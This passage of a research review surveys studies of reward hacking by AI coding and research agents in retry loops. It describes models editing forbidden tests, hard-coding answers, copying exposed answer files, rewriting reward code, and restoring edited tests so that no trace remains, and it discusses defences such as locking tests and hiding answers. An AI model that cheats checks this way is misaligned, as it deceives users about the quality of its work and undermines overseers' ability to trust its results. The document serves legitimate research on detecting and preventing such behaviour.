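The loop also led to false passes with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini on the easier tasks in the set, but it did not find every exploit. In the hardest task, the model could earn a high reward only by editing the code that computed the reward, and no run did so.

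A model can also learn an exploit from a loop and later use it without one. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on its own high-reward outputs, moving through the tasks from mild to serious. The outputs came from single attempts in one version and from loops of up to five attempts in the other, with the same budget of generated tokens. Each fine-tuned model then got a single attempt at tasks it hadn't trained on. In two of the three repetitions with loop data, the model occasionally rewrote its own reward function, which it never did after training on single attempts.

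That comparison is weak, because the cases were very rare and two of the three single-attempt repetitions stopped early for lack of successful examples. But if the effect is real, it complicates using independent resampling as a baseline. A model trained on the outputs of feedback loops could start with a higher b, and resampling from it would include exploits that feedback originally found.

### Contradictory tests and repeated submissions

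In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues bring the same problem into ordinary programming and call every pass on an altered test suite cheating.

The researchers altered the tests in two ways. For the median function, a *one-off* alteration might change the expected value for `[4, 1, 3, 2]` from 2.5 to 3.5. A *conflicting* alteration would keep the correct test and add another that expects 3.5 for the same list. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the software-repair tasks, the researchers discarded any alteration if the original solution or the unrepaired code could pass the altered tests. This left 349 software-repair tasks, in addition to 103 single-function tasks, each with both kinds of alteration.

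The models cheated in four main ways. Some edited the test, although the instructions forbade it. Others added a special case for the tested input, returned an object that compares equal to anything, or stored information between calls. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for instance, added a counter to database software so that the second call with the same input returned a different name. A pair of conflicting tests requires different answers from the same call, so an ordinary special case can't satisfy both, but a counter like this can.

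On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Editing a test requires access to the file but no information from a failure message, so much of this cheating can't have come from a search guided by the content of the feedback.

In the benchmark's feedback comparison, cheating on the conflicting software tasks rose from 33% to 38% when the agents had up to ten submissions instead of one. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail, but the rise could also be due to the content of the reports or the extra attempts.

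Independent attempts without feedback could easily produce a larger rise than the 5 points measured with up to nine further submissions. Suppose an agent cheats on half the tasks with probability two-thirds and never cheats on the others, so its average cheating rate is 33%. One fresh attempt at every failed task would raise that rate by 11 points, to 44%.

Agents in the single-submission condition probably got feedback too. They had a shell and tools for running code, so they could see several failures before submitting anything. The prompt for the repeated-submission version also included the exact test command.

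In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on altered versions of easy software tasks than on altered versions of hard ones. The fourth premise would suggest the opposite, because if an exploit takes one line whatever the task, models should cheat more when the genuine solution is harder. The researchers think that models may need to understand a complex codebase even to find a shortcut. But every altered task is impossible to solve honestly, however easy the original was, so this result is weak evidence about how a model chooses between a hard solution and an easy exploit.

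### Cheating before the first failure

If failed tests lead a model to an exploit, the exploit should appear after the failures. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) recorded the order of events for three Claude 5.5 models on ImpossibleBench's single-function tasks. The agents could read the tests from the start, run them at any time and make up to three submissions.

Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90, and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. No model passed a conflicting task. Every cheat was a special case, such as an extra branch for one input or a general rule changed to fit the wrong test. These 46 cheats, plus nine from runs where the model was warned of an AI reviewer, gave 55 for the timing analysis.

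In 16 of the 55 cheats, the special case was already in the model's first program, before any test had run. The other 39 came after at least one failed test run. The median cheat came at the fourth turn of the conversation.

Ghosh then tested whether longer streaks of failures preceded cheating by computing the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating run had a longer streak of failures than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the streak is useless for telling the two apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The result was 0.517, with a 95% interval from 0.407 to 0.621.

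Honest runs on impossible tasks keep failing until they end, so they can build up longer streaks than runs that cheat early, which may bias the result. Comparing the runs at the same turn should reduce this bias, but it lowered the value to 0.439. A separate set of Sonnet runs gave 0.634 without the adjustment and 0.446 with it. The analysis was exploratory and covered few cheats, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

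The first failure could also have a stronger effect than later ones. An agent may overlook a wrong expected value when it reads the tests, then notice it when a correct program fails. One failure would be enough to identify the value, and further failures would add nothing. The 39 later cheats are equally consistent with this explanation and with feedback making no difference. The 16 early cheats show that failure isn't necessary when the tests are readable.

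Exploits appear later in some other settings. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) followed models through series of text-based games that contained a planted exploit. The three models that used it often first did so only after several wins and losses, and then almost always used it again. The repetition may reflect learning, or some runs may have been prone to exploits throughout. A rising false-pass share across a mix of easy and hard tasks is ambiguous in the same way.

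Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, also found that exploits started late. In 51 runs where they could locate the first sign of an exploit, it appeared a median of 71% of the way through. They linked 27 of these exploits to something the agent had just observed, such as exposed answer labels or a lax scoring rule. Claude may therefore have cheated earlier because it saw the opportunity sooner. A wrong expected value in a test file is visible at once, whereas a research agent may work for a long time before it opens the file with the labels.

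### Following a wrong test

In *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which the messages mattered much more. Each programming problem had four public tests, and the loop returned one failing test per round without showing the others. A larger set of hidden tests measured whether the program was correct. To see how models respond to bad feedback, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, so that no correct program could pass them, and left the other two correct.

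The researchers tested the models on 184 altered problems, with 16 separate runs each, and every model revised its program up to eight times. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests. The last two rows are for models trained with Cobalt, the researchers' training method.

| Model | First program | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
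| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B with Cobalt | 47.0 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 8B with Cobalt and wrong tests in training | 47.7 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |

Independent attempts would have stayed at the first column's accuracy on average, because each would start from the original problem. With feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 17.7 points over eight revisions, although it improved steadily when the same kind of loop returned correct tests. GPT-5 lost 11 points after one revision, and then its accuracy alternately rose and fell. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 changed its program to fit the latest message, so a wrong test broke the program and a correct one later repaired it.

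Accuracy may have dropped because the models used the incorrect feedback, or because a model might damage a correct program after any notice of failure, even one without a diagnosis. The experiment had no placebo to measure the second effect. But the researchers also counted revisions in which the model had just received a swapped test and changed a program that failed it into one that passed both it and the two correct public tests. GPT-5 made 879 such revisions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 698, in each case across about a tenth of all runs. The obvious explanation is that the models copied a value from the message, so these frontier models did use its content. This result partly fills a gap left by the placebo experiments, which mostly tested small models.

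Most of these changes didn't look like cheating. The researchers defined three kinds. *Hard coding* adds a branch for the specific input, *logic overfitting* adjusts a more general rule to fit it, and *semantic drifting* makes the program solve a different problem. GPT-5 sorted the changes into these kinds and agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 hand-labelled examples. Semantic drifting was the most common kind for most models, at 40% to 70%. In one run, a program that tested for prime numbers began to treat 2 as not prime, with a comment that this matched the feedback.

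A model that treats a wrong test as correct can therefore gradually arrive at an exploit even if it would not cheat on purpose. The user still gets a wrong program, and the error may be harder to recognise than a special case because the code looks like a genuine solution to a slightly different problem.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary loops. Half the public tests were wrong, a far higher proportion than most developers would expect in their own test suites. A program also counted as a hack if it passed just one of the two swapped tests, but a threshold loop that required all four tests would reject such a program. Many of the programs counted as hacks therefore passed only some of the tests needed for a false pass.

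Cobalt trains a model to write the next program in a partly finished debugging session. A reference model first produces sessions of up to three attempts, and the training rewards programs mainly by how many tests they pass. On LiveCodeBench, this raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy after eight revisions from 32.3% to 38.5%. But all the feedback in these sessions was correct, and the trained model relied on feedback too heavily. After a preliminary round of fine-tuning and then Cobalt, the number of revisions made to satisfy a wrong test rose from 229 to 855.

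Chen and colleagues remedied this by including wrong feedback in the training. They took the existing sessions, swapped expected outputs as before, and reran the last program to produce misleading messages, which gave 6,894 extra examples for Qwen3 8B. The number of revisions that followed a wrong test fell from 855 to 85, and accuracy on the altered problems stayed above its starting level through all eight revisions. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell by about half a point.

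A second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, improved less. Its count fell from 196 to 119, and by the eighth revision its accuracy had dropped below its starting point. Training and evaluation both used swapped outputs, so the results don't show whether the models would resist other errors, such as a test that checks an outdated requirement.

### Search, willingness and visible tests

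The experiments suggest three possible causes of exploits in a retry loop. The feedback may show the generator how to pass, which is the search account. Failure itself may make the model more likely to cheat, whatever the feedback contains. Or the model may be able to read the tests from the start, in which case the loop contributes little.

Visible tests explain a large part of the cheating by coding agents. Most of the cheating in ImpossibleBench took only a single submission, and cheating nearly disappeared when the researchers hid the tests. The 16 special cases that Claude wrote before running any test also fit this explanation.

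But visible tests can't explain why models behave so differently. Sonnet 5.5 cheated about eight times as often as Opus 5.5 on the one-off tasks, though both had the same files and feedback, and Opus was very likely able to write a special case too. Adding one sentence to the instructions also cut Sonnet's cheating sharply, even though the tests and their results stayed the same.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments that help separate agents' willingness to cheat from their knowledge of how to do it. The tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. Showing agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions stated that code passing the visible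 tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The sentence gave no method for passing the faulty test, but it was associated with a larger increase in cheating than the working cheat was.

Seeing failures also increased cheating, from none of the agents when they had no earlier work to look at to 14% when they could see six teammates' honest programs fail. The teammates' code contained no exploit to copy. But six failures from apparently correct programs are strong evidence that a test is wrong, so the agents may have learned something about the checker as well as becoming more willing to cheat. A model's own failures might affect it differently from its teammates' failures.

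Seeing how to cheat doesn't make every model do it. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other models may need to fail before they use a cheat they have already seen. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, for example, agents began to copy a trick after a failure report. The report may have mattered mainly because it showed that the honest program wasn't good enough.

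The search account is best supported where the generator can't see the tests. In the experiment with swapped outputs, the model learned a wrong expected value from a feedback message and changed its program to match. The checklist experiment supports a simpler form of search, in which there are only two answers and rejecting one leaves the other. In both experiments, the checker rejected honest work. They show that feedback can lead a model to exploits that independent attempts rarely or never produce, but they don't show that it leads to exploits more readily than to genuine solutions.

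There is little direct evidence for ordinary tasks, where a sound solution exists and would pass. *Falsification, Not Exposure* found no increase in false passes on such tasks, but it used very small models and had few successes to compare. The fourth premise is plausible for hard tasks with tests that check little, but it has not been tested directly on a strong model.

### An experiment that would separate them

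A suitable experiment would need tasks that the generator can sometimes solve, each with a few visible tests and a much larger held-out check. The visible tests should be correct but incomplete, so that a pass can be genuine or false. Impossible tasks could form a separate group, since they measure cheating clearly but can't show whether feedback favours an exploit over a solution.

Every run would begin with one failed program. The researchers would copy the run at that point and continue each copy with independent resampling, placebo feedback, or a diagnosis that gives a failing input and its expected value.

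Copying the runs gives all three conditions the same tasks, so a difference between them can't come from one condition having harder tasks. The researchers would repeat the experiment with the tests hidden and with the tests readable from the start. The agent shouldn't be able to run the visible tests during an attempt, because their output would give it a diagnosis in all three conditions.

Each account makes a different prediction about the number of exploits:

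| Account | Tests hidden | Tests readable |
|---|---|---|
| Search through feedback | More with the diagnosis than with the placebo | The diagnosis adds little, since the expected values are already visible |
| Willingness after failure | More with the placebo than with resampling, but only exploits that need no expected values | More with the placebo than with resampling |
| Sight of the tests | Few in any condition | Common in all three conditions, including resampling |

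The accounts can all be partly true, and the experiment could measure how much each contributes. If the diagnosis doubled the number of exploits when the tests were hidden but made no difference when they were readable, most of its effect would come from revealing expected values. The researchers could study willingness more closely by varying the number of failure notices while keeping the diagnosis the same.

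They would also have to measure genuine passes. Suppose that under resampling the genuine-pass rate g is 0.10 and the false-pass rate b is 0.002, so about 2% of passes are false. A placebo that makes the model produce near copies might halve both rates, which would reduce the number of exploits but leave the false-pass share unchanged. A diagnosis might raise g to 0.20 and b to 0.02. The loop would then solve more tasks at each attempt, but the false-pass share would rise to 9%.

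In the closest existing comparison, Huang and colleagues told agents to get known exploits past a panel of reviewing models. The agents succeeded on 40.5% of model–task pairs with detailed feedback and 20.3% with a bare rejection. The detailed feedback also included the history of earlier attempts, so the gap can't be attributed to the reviewers' reasons alone. Because the agents were told to evade review, the results are also weak evidence about agents that are trying to solve the task.

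The proposed experiment would need about 1,100 accepted programs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-pass share from 2% to 4%. That figure assumes that the programs are independent, but programs for the same task are not, so the experiment would need many different tasks. The held-out check's error rate would also have to be much lower than the 2% false-pass share it is meant to measure.

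## Loops guided by a score or a grader's comments

Many loops have no pass mark. The checker returns a score or a written critique, the generator attempts a better solution, and the loop ends when the budget runs out. A score lets the search improve in small steps, but without a pass mark, the search continues after finding a good solution and replaces it with anything that scores higher.

The extra rounds raise the chance of ending with an exploit even if feedback has no effect. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance in each round of finding an exploit that outscores every genuine solution. If a genuine solution reaches the pass mark in five rounds, a loop that stops there has about a 5% chance of ending with an exploit. A loop that runs for 100 rounds and keeps its best attempt has a 63% chance.

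*SpecBench* has 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests for the agent and held-out tests that combine the same features. On one task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it because it scored higher on the visible tests. A pass mark protects a loop from this only if a genuine solution can reach it. Here, a mark of 50% would have stopped the loop at the real compiler, but a mark of 90% would have accepted the table unless a genuine compiler had reached 90% first.

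Without a pass mark, no output counts as accepted, so the false-pass share has no meaning. Researchers instead measure the gap between the score that guides the loop and the score on a held-out check:

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out.

The table's gap was 97 percentage points, but a large gap doesn't prove that the agent found an exploit. Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench, and more of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision and without using SpecBench, had a gap of 14.5 points. It compiled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, which its developers' tests had never covered.

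### Essays revised for a judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, measured such a gap in prose. They started with 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model judged each essay, commenting on it and scoring it out of ten for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality. A second copy revised the essay in response, and the pair repeated this five times. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and let each copy see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 series of essays per model.

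Three human raters with a background in the humanities marked each essay using the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same series. The researchers also had a fresh copy of the judge mark each essay without seeing the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human marks and stayed high, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other items, the human marks either stopped improving after the first revision or fell towards the end. With GPT-4, the judge also gave higher marks than the human raters, but the gap was smaller and the human marks rose in the later rounds.

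The fresh copy of the judge gave marks that stayed close to the human ones, so the revised essays didn't contain writing that GPT-3.5 overrates in general. The marks were inflated only when the judge had seen the conversation. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share the same weaknesses and move towards an essay that both misjudge, but a fresh copy of the model should have those weaknesses too. The judge may instead treat the essay as improved because it has seen the author follow its advice.

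The length of the judge's history can't fully explain the gap. The gap was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, even when the judge saw three and the author saw one. Each setting had only 23 essays, so the tests could have missed a real gap.

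The experiment shows that a judge's scores can rise inside a loop while quality stops improving. It had no condition in which the author revised without comments, so it doesn't show that the comments led the author to an exploit.

### Model graders since then

In another experiment, the outputs themselves became misleading. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma 3 model on school mathematics problems and rewarded answers that the model itself judged correct. After one round of training, the share of answers it approved rose in three of five repetitions. In one of these, the share rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. The share of wrong answers accepted by a different model, Qwen3-4B, also rose, from 35% to 62%. In the other two repetitions, the Gemma model's approval rate fell slightly.

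This result came from training, which changes the model's weights, so it may not carry over to retries within a conversation. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares three ways of optimizing against a faulty grader: training the model, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. None is always the most vulnerable, because the behaviour each method favours depends on where the fault in the scoring lies.

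*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes retry loops from several months of production work on contract review and code assessment. In one system, a model drafts changes to a prompt and a second model grades them. When the grader rejects a draft, its comments go back to the first model, which gets up to three attempts. The first model keeps the conversation between attempts, so the grader's objections accumulate in its context. According to Wahi, this is how such a loop can end up satisfying the grader instead of the task.

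In an early prototype, a model rated codebases from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then returned prose without any ratings, and the scoring software filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because the reference scores were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the placeholder.

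The fault was in the scoring software, and the optimiser didn't need any information about it. The case also shows how a pass mark differs from an open-ended score. A loop that required an average error below 0.5 would have rejected both versions, but this loop kept any change that lowered the error.

### A user who keeps asking for more

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied coding agents whose user tracks a single score. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions, using tabular, text or image data. In each of up to 30 rounds, the agent edits a small repository and runs an evaluation, then a simulated user reports the *public score* and asks for a higher one. The agent's workspace contains the examples used to compute the public score, along with their correct answers. A *private score*, which the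 agent never sees, measures performance on other examples.

The researchers call a run exploitative if the agent uses those answers to raise the public score, for example by copying them into its predictions or training on them. GPT-5.4 made the final decision on each suspicious round. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 197 of 214 sampled rounds. Of its 17 errors, 15 were missed exploits, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

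Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, and 403 of the 1,326 runs, or 30%, were exploitative. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results give 403.) Exploits appeared on every task and with every agent except Llama 3.3 70B. GPT models exploited the answers in 61% of their runs, mostly by copying them. Claude models did so in 27% of theirs, more often by training on them.

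An exploit can leave the private score at zero or hardly affect it. On a task of locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the stored answers into predictions and got a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00. On a Russian text task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers and got a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.97. Its private score was also 0.97 in a run where the instructions forbade copying the answers.

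Stronger agents exploited the answers more often. Across the 13 agents, the correlation between performance on the private examples and the exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. SpecBench found the opposite pattern, with smaller gaps for stronger models. The two benchmarks measure different things, since SpecBench's gap also includes honest programs that a weak model couldn't get to work. A stronger agent could do better honest work and still be more likely to use an exposed answer file. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between model families, because the 13 agents came from only four families.

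### How much the returned score explains

Copying an answer file requires no feedback, so the loop's score may have had little to do with many of these exploits. A pilot experiment supports this. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs of a task that involved predicting a yes-or-no label from census data, and they exploited the answers in all ten. The public score reached 100% in every run, while average accuracy on the private examples stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4's first exploit came in round 1.4 on average, so at least three of its five runs must have exploited the answers in the first round, before any score came back. Claude's first exploit came in round 3.6 on average, often after several ordinary attempts, so the score could more easily have had an effect.

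Exploits came later in the main benchmark, where the median first exploit in exploitative runs was in round 7 for GPT models and round 10 for Claude models. An agent may take a shortcut when its score stops rising, but over the same rounds the user's demands also accumulated and the agent had more chances to open the answer file.

Chen and colleagues also varied the tone of the user's messages but reported the score the same way. Four agents each attempted three tasks once at every level of pressure, so each row in the table covers 12 runs. Private performance is the agents' average rank on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

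| Tone of the user's messages | Exploited by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Private performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 25.0% | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Medium pressure | 58.3% | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High pressure (the default) | 75.0% | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Hostile | 41.7% | 12.17 | 0.31 |

By round 5, three of 12 runs had an exploit under low pressure, compared with nine of 12 under high pressure. The form of the score was the same, so the difference must come from the user's tone or from chance. With so few runs, chance may also explain why the hostile messages partly reversed the trend.

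The instructions had an even larger effect. All 12 runs were exploitative with the default prompt, and nine were when the prompt described the exposed answers as belonging to a held-out test set. In one of those nine, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it shouldn't train on the answers, then copied them into its predictions. Only one run was exploitative when the prompt explicitly forbade using the answers for training, tuning or prediction, even though the model could still read the answers and receive scores.

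These loops also had an unusual stopping rule, in which the user kept asking for more until the public score was perfect. Honest work on real data seldom achieves that. In the pilot, the user's messages mentioned a target of 95% accuracy, although the private results suggest that honest methods reached only about 81%. In effect, only an exploit could meet the user's demand, much as only an exploit can pass the contradictory tests in ImpossibleBench.

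None of the experiments removed only the score, so they can't measure its effect. A suitable test would use the same user messages with and without the score, and repeat both conditions with the answers hidden. Hiding the answers and returning only a score would recreate the leaderboard setting, where Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting by research agents.

### From 10 steps to 100

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that in longer searches, hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This is the early study included in *SpecBench*.

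The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. On 43 GPU tasks, each model rewrote a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. An optimisation counted as hacking if the kernel ran faster on its own but training failed or got no faster. For the ten algorithmic problems, the public score came from a limited set of test cases and the private score came from the full set.

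This definition also counts some legitimate optimisations as hacking. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time and an agent makes it run 1.2 times as fast. Training time falls by only about 0.3%, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide, so the optimisation would count as hacking even though the faster kernel works correctly. Other cases were real exploits, such as turning off the calculations that a model needs in order to learn.

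The 26.4% and 57.8% figures are from the GPU tasks. Each is the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a private gain, so they are not directly comparable with the 73.8% of GPU optimisations that counted as hacking overall. The researchers think that early steps capture most of the legitimate improvements and that later steps increasingly produce exploits.

The study doesn't show that feedback caused the rise, because a mix of easy and hard kernels could produce the same rise and there were no independent attempts for comparison.

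In SpecBench's main experiments, the gap between visible and held-out scores also persisted as the search continued. In several settings it grew, especially among the worst cases. These searches were not compared with independent attempts either.

The study also tested self-critique, in which the model reviewed its search history at certain steps and assessed whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it found a likely exploit, later prompts included a warning about it. The table gives the share of optimisations that counted as hacking.

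| When the model reviewed its search | GPU kernels | Algorithmic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with a 10% chance | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with a 15% chance | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with a 20% chance | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Part of this pattern is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for reviews to help at 15% but not at 10% or 20%. Runs reviewed after each new best score had the lowest hacking rate on kernels but the highest on algorithmic problems. The reviews added no tests, and the search still used the public score to choose which programs to keep.

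The models' ranking by hacking rate also changed with the task, so a model's rate on one kind of task is a poor guide to its rate on another. Without reviews, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels, at 84.0%, and the lowest on algorithmic problems, at 33.3%. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on algorithmic problems.

Selecting by score doesn't always favour hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI agent and selected new versions by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested these agents on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the grading, using a similar comparison of kernel speed and real benefit. Successive selected agents tended to hack in a smaller share of the 38 test cases. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the fall.

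### Two agents in the same loop

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents under the same score. In *autoresearch*, an agent works unattended with a dataset, a scoring script and one file it may edit, and keeps a change only if the score improves. The task came from an app that checks whether people have memorised passages of the Quran. The program had to identify the verses in an imperfect speech transcript, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that weren't recitation.

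Claude Code and Codex each made three runs with the same instructions and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The score was the sum of three kinds of error, so lower was better. A program that did nothing scored 2.0.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per run | 12–13 | 16–30 |
| Final score | 0.062–0.088 | 0.005–0.010 |
| Verse numbers written into the program | 0 | 19–41 |

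Both agents arrived at the same general algorithm. After 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044. It then kept going, and much of its later improvement came from adding answers for individual recordings. One of its programs contained a garbled transcript paired directly with the correct verse.

The instructions told the agents to stop when they reached the budget or after about 15 experiments without improvement. Claude stopped after discarding at most four changes and, judging by its usual pace, after well under an hour. It had in effect decided for itself what score was good enough, and it also refused to add special cases. Codex kept trying to raise its score for longer, which the instructions allowed.

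The returned message probably mattered more here than in AgentPressureBench. After an error, the scoring script printed the expected verse numbers, which Askarbekuly and colleagues identify as the values Codex wrote into its programs. Codex could tell from the score that it could still be raised, and could copy the answer from the message. Claude received the same kind of message but didn't use it this way.

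In a second study, the researchers added held-out recordings, told both agents about them, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, and isolated the runs from each other. None of the final programs contained memorised verse numbers. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, we can't tell which was responsible.

Codex's programs also did better on the held-out recordings. Their combined error in identifying and splitting verses averaged 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude's. The agent that had memorised answers in the first study could therefore also write the better general algorithm. However, one Codex program mistook a recording that wasn't recitation for a Quranic verse, which made its total score much worse. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so that part of the comparison is unreliable. The study ran each agent three times on a single task, so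 it doesn't establish lasting traits of either model.

### Trying to beat published scientific results

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents an open-ended goal, which was to improve on the best published result on a scientific benchmark. In a pilot, the agent received the paper, the original code and the data as its authors had released them. On 5 of the 12 tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation in at least one of four ways:

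- It reported results from only a favourable part of the test set.
- It used information from the test set to choose or adjust its model.
- It changed the scoring method.
- It wrote final outputs directly into the program or copied earlier predictions.

Some of this is due more to the state of the code than to the search. Many of the repositories lacked a clear definition of the score, a fixed split between training and test data, or complete scripts. An agent that has to fill these gaps can choose an option that favours its own result, and the same agent reported the final score.

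For the main experiment, the researchers repaired the code and kept the test data away from the agent that did the work. A separate agent ran the final test, and another audited the record for gaming. Four agents worked for up to 12 hours on each of 25 tasks, and the auditors flagged none of the runs. To check the auditors, the researchers had three different agents audit half the runs again. They also tested the auditors on known cases of cheating from the pilot, and the auditors caught them. The researchers changed too much at once in the main experiment to show which safeguard mattered.

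On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one agent improved on the published result. On a task of finding cones in images of Mars, Claude Opus 4.6 switched to a more suitable object detector and raised average precision from 16.5 to 30.4. The largest improvement was on an electrical power network problem, where Claude cut the average error by 64.4%, partly by adding the evaluation measure to the training objective. This gain carried over to held-out data, but the held-out test uses the same measure, so it can't show whether that measure captures everything an engineer needs.

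## Changing the feedback and the final check

A designer can change a retry loop at several points, and most of the changes weaken one of the four premises.

| Change to the loop | What it weakens |
|---|---|
| Hiding the tests, or sending shorter messages | Premise 2: the generator receives information about how to satisfy the checker |
| Limiting retries, or restarting from the original prompt | Premise 3: the generator uses that information |
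| Letting the generator report a faulty task | Premise 4: an exploit is easier to reach than a genuine solution |
| Adding a check that the generator never sees | Premise 1: the checker accepts some false passes |
| Forbidding exploits in the instructions | The generator's willingness to use an exploit, which is not among the premises |

Any of these changes can also make a genuine pass less likely. The share of passes that are false falls only if a change reduces b, the chance of a false pass, by a larger factor than it reduces g, the chance of a genuine pass.

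### Hiding or locking the tests

A generator can copy an expected value from a test file as easily as from a failure message, so shortening the messages achieves little if it can read the file. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments on ImpossibleBench's software tasks, agents could read and edit the tests by default. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. Most of the few remaining passes came from programs that the models had apparently written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

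Hiding the tests also lowered success on the original, solvable tasks. One likely reason is that tests often contain requirements missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran a code-writing tool on MBPP with and without the tests in its first prompt. With the tests, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% on average. Without them, it raised the number nearly tenfold, and after that the number changed similarly in both versions. The models could evidently write most of these programs once they knew what the tests required. A designer who hides the tests can recover some of this loss by adding the missing requirements to the description.

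In the third setting, agents could read the tests, but the scoring process undid any edits. Success on the original tasks recovered, and cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing tests. Agents could still cheat by using special cases and objects that compare equal to anything.

Undoing test edits at the end of a run is weaker than locking the test file. Ghosh found three runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed a test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next action. The finished files showed no trace of the edits, and only one of the three runs ended in a false pass. A lock would have prevented all three edits and would rarely interfere with the work, since few tasks require the agent to change its own tests.

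### Sending less back

The simplest way to shorten a message is to leave out the expected value. The message still identifies which input failed, but the generator has to work out the answer from the task description. How much performance drops depends on how well the model uses test output. GPT-4o lost only about three percentage points when Lalonde and colleagues replaced the output with a bare failure notice, whereas feedback helped far more on the puzzles Menet and colleagues used.

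Loops guided by a score need a different rule, because the generator has to know whether it is making progress. Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for this purpose. It stores the best score released so far and a step size η, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden examples.
2. If the score beats the stored best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, release it, and store it as the new best.
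3. Otherwise, release the old best again.

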